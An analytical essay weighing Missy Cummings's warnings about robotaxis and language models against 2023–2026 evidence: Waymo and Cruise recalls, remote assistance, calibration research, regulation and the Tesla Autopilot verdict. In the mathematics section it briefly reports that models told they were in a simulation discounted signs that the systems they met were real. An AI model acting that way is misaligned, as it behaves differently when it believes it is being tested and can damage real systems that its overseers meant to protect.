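The reported harm is small. Waymo's school bus filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall, and one collision in the incidents that led to the hand-signal recall. Federal agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

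The school bus case most clearly challenges the idea that one update corrects every car at once. Waymos slowed or stopped for buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then drove past them. Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet on November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

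The update clearly did not remove the defect, though it may have reduced the number of incidents per mile, since the fleet was growing and the incidents accumulated over a year. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reported Waymo's reply that it has received no citations for school bus violations since March 2026, but citations count only the violations that someone ticketed. Waymo has also declined requests to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

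The freeway problem came back too. CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, traced the June recall to incidents in April and May, when robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

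One Waymo also tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock and staying behind the police. He argues that driving is partly social behavior, with many situations that no written rule covers. The collision behind the hand-signal recall also involved a car losing sight of something. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

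School buses and police officers directing traffic have been on American roads for generations, so the software probably handled them poorly from the start, and few of these failures are due to drift. The freeway incidents fit Cummings's lesson better. Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, and expanding onto freeways is much like her example of moving a fleet to a city with different buses.

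The industry is right about how fast a correction can reach the fleet, but engineers still have to find one that works. A bad update reaches the fleet just as quickly, as Cruise's did in January 2023.

### Safe stops and remote assistance

A robotaxi that can't make sense of a scene is supposed to stop safely, either where it is or at the side of the road. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action might be safer. A minor problem can also trigger a stop. In February 2023 a Waymo held up traffic in San Francisco because someone had left a back door slightly open.

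Remote assistance is meant to get the car moving again. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or approves a maneuver, but generally doesn't steer or brake. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell how many workers a growing fleet needs.

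About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, and Waymo requires them to have a local driver's license but not a US one. The average one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff and 150 milliseconds for its US staff. The companies that answered reported averages from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Tesla said its workers can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

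The inquiry overstates the importance of these delays. A quarter of a second matters when someone is steering from a distance, but hardly at all when a stationary car needs advice. The time a car waits for a free worker matters more, but the findings don't cover it.

The worry that remote workers will give cars bad advice is more convincing. The companies said their software would ignore unsafe guidance, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Wilson says a worker who misidentified a school bus was in Novi, Michigan, so foreign licenses don't explain that error.

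Several companies told Markey's office that their cars will stop, usually at the roadside, if they can't reach remote staff in time. That is sensible for one car, but a network failure can stop cars across a whole neighborhood. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the operations center and caused a huge traffic jam.

Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and its cars stalled in the streets. The company said afterward that its software treats a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the staff couldn't keep up and the answers came late. At Cruise the connection had failed instead, but both companies had a backup that worked for one car at a time and broke down when many needed it together.

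### Blocked emergency vehicles

NHTSA found no crash or injury in any of the cases of stalled Cruise cars it reviewed. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops. The absence of crashes and injuries is reassuring about collisions, but counting them can easily miss patients whose ambulances arrived late because of a stalled car.

Firefighters had many complaints about self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum lists Cruise cars that drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, and says a firefighter had to break one car's window to get it off the scene. Waymo had similar problems. In August 2023, a week after California regulators let both companies charge for rides around the clock, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

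Cummings had warned that the public might reject the technology if a stopped robotaxi kept a dying person from reaching the hospital in time. According to San Francisco's fire department, two stopped Cruise cars delayed an ambulance that same month while it was carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied causing the delay and said the ambulance had room to pass.

The public did not turn decisively against robotaxis. Cruise kept its permits until October and lost them over the dragging, while Waymo has grown from about 250 cars in 2023 to 4,488. But fleet size is a poor measure of public opinion, and the ambulance case was only a partial test of her forecast because its facts were disputed.

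## Language models and government oversight

The evidence so far comes from cars, but Cummings meant her lessons to apply to language models too. How well they apply depends partly on how similar the two technologies are.

Robotaxi software in 2023 partly resembled a language model. A robotaxi ran a chain of separate programs on lidar, radar and camera data, with hand-written rules on top, while a language model was one network working on text. The closest similarity was in the robotaxi's prediction step. *MotionLM*, by Seff, Cera and colleagues at Waymo (2023), describes a network that divides the paths of cars and pedestrians into small movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token.

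Driving software has since moved closer to her description. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), also at Waymo, built *EMMA*, an experimental system based on Google's Gemini that takes in camera images and writes out the car's path as text. In December 2025 Waymo said its driving software included a vision-language model, trained with Gemini, that helps with rare and complicated scenes. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes the same change in robots and drones, where models increasingly turn images and instructions directly into movement.

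This strengthens her premise that self-driving cars work like chatbots, but it also weakens her conclusion. If cars now work more like chatbots and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, statistical prediction can't be as unfit for driving as she suggested. That inference is loose, though, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, safety checks and remote staff, and nobody outside the company can say how much the chatbot-like part contributes to their safety.

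Cummings compares self-driving cars with language models because both hallucinate, meaning they produce something false but plausible. In an interview with The Deep View around late 2024, she called hallucination the "number one showstopper" for both technologies and said the problem was the same in computer vision as in generative AI. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to cars only by analogy, defining a hallucination by its effect on what the car perceives, regardless of its cause.

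Researchers ran 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without signals and fed false perceptions to the car's control software in 9,661 of them. Phantom objects, missed objects, blind regions and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The result for phantom objects supports Cummings's worry about cars that see things that aren't there. The simulations don't show whether cars and chatbots go wrong for the same reason, and if the causes differ, a fix for one may not help the other.

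### Knowing when to decline

Cummings overstated the case when she wrote in 2023 that language models have no ability to assess whether their estimates are good enough. Researchers test this ability by measuring calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 80 percent to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published four months before her essay, showed that GPT-4 was close to well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, though its calibration got worse after OpenAI trained it to be a chat assistant.

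Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the remaining hallucination problem on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero, so a model that always guesses gets a better score. They propose penalizing wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only above 90 percent confidence, because at exactly 90 percent the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

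OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on short factual questions chosen to be hard. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of them, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors for almost the same number of correct answers, which a system unable to estimate its own uncertainty could not have done. But it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Both models are now out of date, so the result is better evidence that models can estimate their uncertainty than of how well they do it today.

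When a model controls a moving machine, someone must decide how much uncertainty is too much, even if the model is well calibrated. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (2024) gives the example of a cooking robot that wrongly concludes the stove is off, and suggests that the robot ask when it is unsure. It also argues that confidence in an action doesn't prove the action is safe, and calls for a separate check before the machine moves.

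Or gives the example of a warehouse robot traveling at 1.2 meters per second. It covers 0.3 meters before it begins to brake and another 0.45 while braking, so with a margin of 0.2 it needs 0.95 meters of clear space. If its view is blocked and only 0.8 meters are known to be clear, it should not proceed, however confident the model is in the route. Or runs a company in this field and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. The check also offers a way around Cummings's objection, since it doesn't require the model to have judgment. It does require a reliable estimate of the clear distance, which Cruise's software lacked when its car dragged the pedestrian.

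### Wording and new information

Her claim that a small change in a question changes the reply has held up better. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 198 science questions, asking each one 100 times under several wordings. Asking politely helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the effects mostly canceled out over the whole set. The average therefore hides how much wording can matter to someone who asks one question once. Some of the variation comes from the program picking among likely tokens partly at random, not from the wording. A different reply also isn't always worse.

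She also wrote that a language model can't learn about a new phenomenon until it is common enough to enter the training data. That is roughly true of the weights, but a model can also use facts in the text it is given, because that text affects each token it generates. A user can paste in this morning's report and ask about it, and a program can add the results of a web search. Chatbots with web search were already on the market when she wrote this.

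Search doesn't remove the errors. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four leading assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 percent. The assistants have improved since, but a test that NPR reported in November 2026 suggests the problem remains. Seven chatbots answered questions about how to vote in the US midterms, and 14 percent of October's answers were wrong or outdated. That is a high rate for basic factual questions with official answers online, where a mistake can lead someone to lose their vote. The test is the best recent evidence for Cummings's side.

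A robotaxi has less help of this kind. Its company can send it a new map or refer a question to remote staff, but the car can't look up what a rolling roadblock is while approaching one at 65 mph.

### Mathematics and radiology

Cummings said that language models, like IBM's question-answering system Watson before them, had "no real knowledge." She didn't define the phrase, but she tied it to judgment under uncertainty, and her 2021 paper had put expertise at the far end of what machine learning could do. AI results in mathematics have since tested that ranking. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved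 within six months, during a wave of AI results.

These systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts, and no archive contained the answers. If that counts as expertise, they have it, and the view that machine learning can manage only routine skills is wrong for mathematics. Her narrower point about uncertainty still holds, because a mathematical problem states everything the solver needs and a checker can reject a bad proof, while a driver has neither advantage. The closest match to her third lesson comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that when testers had told models they were in a simulation, the models discounted signs that the systems they encountered were real.

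Her example of radiologists is correct but doesn't prove much. She wrote that some experts had wanted to stop training radiologists and that the feared job losses never came. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that US residency programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that average pay reached $520,000. But employment is a poor test of what software can do. Mousa attributes the demand partly to software performing worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, which supports Cummings's argument, but also to legal and insurance barriers and the rest of a radiologist's work, which do not. Watson is also a doubtful precursor to language models. It searched stored documents and ranked possible answers, so "consulting an archive" describes Watson better than ChatGPT.

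### Where driving and text differ

A car at 40 mph travels 59 feet in a second, and even stopping can cause a crash. A language model can usually take minutes, check its work, or decline to answer with little harm. Success in text is therefore weak evidence about driving, and a bad split-second forecast by a Cruise car is weak evidence about a model that has time to check its work.

Driving is easier to measure, however. A robotaxi works in a fixed area, and researchers can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. That standard is high. Steven Shladover, a transportation engineer, calculated in Scientific American that Americans have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in 61,000 hours. Few uses of language models have a similar human error rate for comparison. Cummings says her county wants a chatbot to take emergency calls, but it may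 have no equivalent of the IIHS study to consult.

This may explain an inconsistency in her standards. In the Deep View interview she asked that cars be only "slightly better than your average human driver," but ruled language models out of all safety-critical work because nobody can guarantee that their answers are correct, though nobody can guarantee that a human driver won't make mistakes either. If her real objection is that no one has measured the models' error rate, it is a good one, and measurement would answer it. She has since put it more in those terms. *Assured autonomy* (2025) cites her argument for keeping generative AI out of the control of weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, which is at least a condition they could meet.

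### Oversight since 2023

Cummings wanted regulators to approve automated driving before it reached the road. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. On *Missy Cummings*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast from about January 2025, she proposed a two-stage test. The software would first have to classify a series of images correctly with high probability, then do the same with moving objects. The first stage would not have caught the fault behind Cruise's bus crash, because Cruise's software recognized the bus but mispredicted its movement. A useful test would also have to cover prediction and planning.

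Federal policy has mostly moved the other way. On the podcast, Cummings expected the incoming Trump administration to rescind the Standing General Order. NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies now have to report a robotaxi crash with only property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing. The new threshold makes robotaxi figures easier to compare with police reports, but it also excludes minor incidents that can reveal a fault early. Cummings says that reports under the order gave NHTSA its first evidence of phantom braking in self-driving cars.

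In August 2025 the agency exempted Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals, from several standards for equipment such as mirrors and windshield wipers, so that the company could demonstrate the cars on public roads. The agency therefore gave an automated car federal permission without examining its driving in the way Cummings had in mind.

Her complaint about expertise looks stronger than it did in 2023. Reuters reported in 2025 that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its staff to a departure program. Headcount doesn't measure technical skill, but losses that large make it unlikely that the agency has gained much. Even Waymo and Tesla urged Congress in February 2026 to set federal safety standards, and a Tesla vice president wanted lawmakers to give NHTSA the capacity for the job, according to The Washington Times (2026).

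A hearing in California that March showed why officials need people who can check figures. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), Ariel Wolf, the lawyer for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told senators that automated vehicles had cut serious injuries and crashes by 92 percent. Later, answering a question, he described this as a reduction in fatalities of up to 92 percent. Waymo itself claims no significant result on deaths. Wolf also cited the 94 percent statistic, adding that the true figure "may be a little bit less." Nobody on the committee challenged either number at that point.

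Cummings was not careful either when she told the same committee that people in the Philippines were controlling California's self-driving cars. Remote workers generally only advise the cars.

California, which issued new rules in 2026, still comes closest to the permits she wanted. But its approach remains consistent with federal self-certification, as Bernard Soriano of the state's motor vehicle department told legislators in testimony published by CalMatters.

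The European Union has gone further in regulating AI in general. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers match Cummings's demand for regulators who can examine a system themselves, but they stop short of a permit system because a company can release a model without the Commission's approval. Their value will depend on whether the Commission can hire people able to do the evaluations, a point Cummings made about regulators in the United States.

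### The Florida verdict

On the podcast, Cummings predicted that if regulators stepped back, the courts would take over, because lawsuits force companies to hand over data. A case against Tesla soon supported her prediction. It concerned a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, when George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot. He had pressed the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. He dropped his phone, and while he reached for it, the car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

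According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on county roads like this one. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of owning the car, and had often parked briefly to reset the system and then continued driving.

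Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that Autopilot lacked the eye monitoring that GM and Ford used, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*. In her deposition, she had conceded that it would be "speculative" to say that without Autopilot, McGee would not have been holding the phone. She has said she does a growing amount of legal work, so she too has an interest in how people assign blame for these crashes.

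Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had hired a forensic expert to recover data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Cummings had predicted something close to this.

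The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber filed a brief against the award on July 9. Three state attorneys general filed another brief that day, asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

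The car detected nearly everything that mattered, although the case is sometimes treated as proof of a failure in the AI's perception. The dispute was about where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and how it kept them attentive. The case therefore supports Cummings's proposal for operating limits much more than it supports her theory of hallucination.

### The cost of delay

Tesla said the verdict would "chill innovation, harm road safety" if it stood, according to Fortune. Tesla has a financial interest in this claim because it owes $243 million, but people with less at stake make a similar argument about robotaxis. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people overrate their own driving, and that this overconfidence slows a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, had earlier compared the situation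 to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* pairs that article with a reply from a forthcoming book, which says regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of automated vehicles. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people also die in trials of cancer drugs, and what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. By Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about 310 injury crashes for every 100 million miles they drive in place of people. If a rule kept those cars parked for a year, people would be hurt in crashes the cars would have avoided, although nobody could identify which people.

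Cummings replies that the benefits depend on where the cars drive. She told the Deep View that robotaxis suit slow city streets and that she would like Waymo in every city, but she doubted it would succeed on highways. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 fits that forecast so far. She also said that a fair statistical comparison with human drivers would need about 250 million commercial miles. Waymo passed that total by June 2026, so by her measure there is now enough evidence on city driving to use. An approval system that followed her reasoning would let Waymo expand in cities and hold it back on freeways, and would still save most of the lives that Slotkin has in mind.

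In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) calls for aviation-style approval that would require cars to be at least ten times safer than people on average and no worse than people in any of the conditions where they operate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than the human rate, so it would fail the first requirement if regulators counted all injuries but pass if they counted only serious ones. Refusing a car that prevents four out of five injury crashes because it doesn't prevent nine out of ten seems hard to justify, unless the refusal quickly leads to a better car. The second requirement makes more sense because it stops a company from using easy miles to hide a bad record elsewhere.

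Robotaxis are also not the only way to prevent these deaths. In Senate testimony published by Stanford CIS (2026), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that driverless cars don't explain the difference. Smith's best proxy for the safety of such cars is the trustworthiness of the company that runs them, a test Cruise would have failed the morning after its crash.
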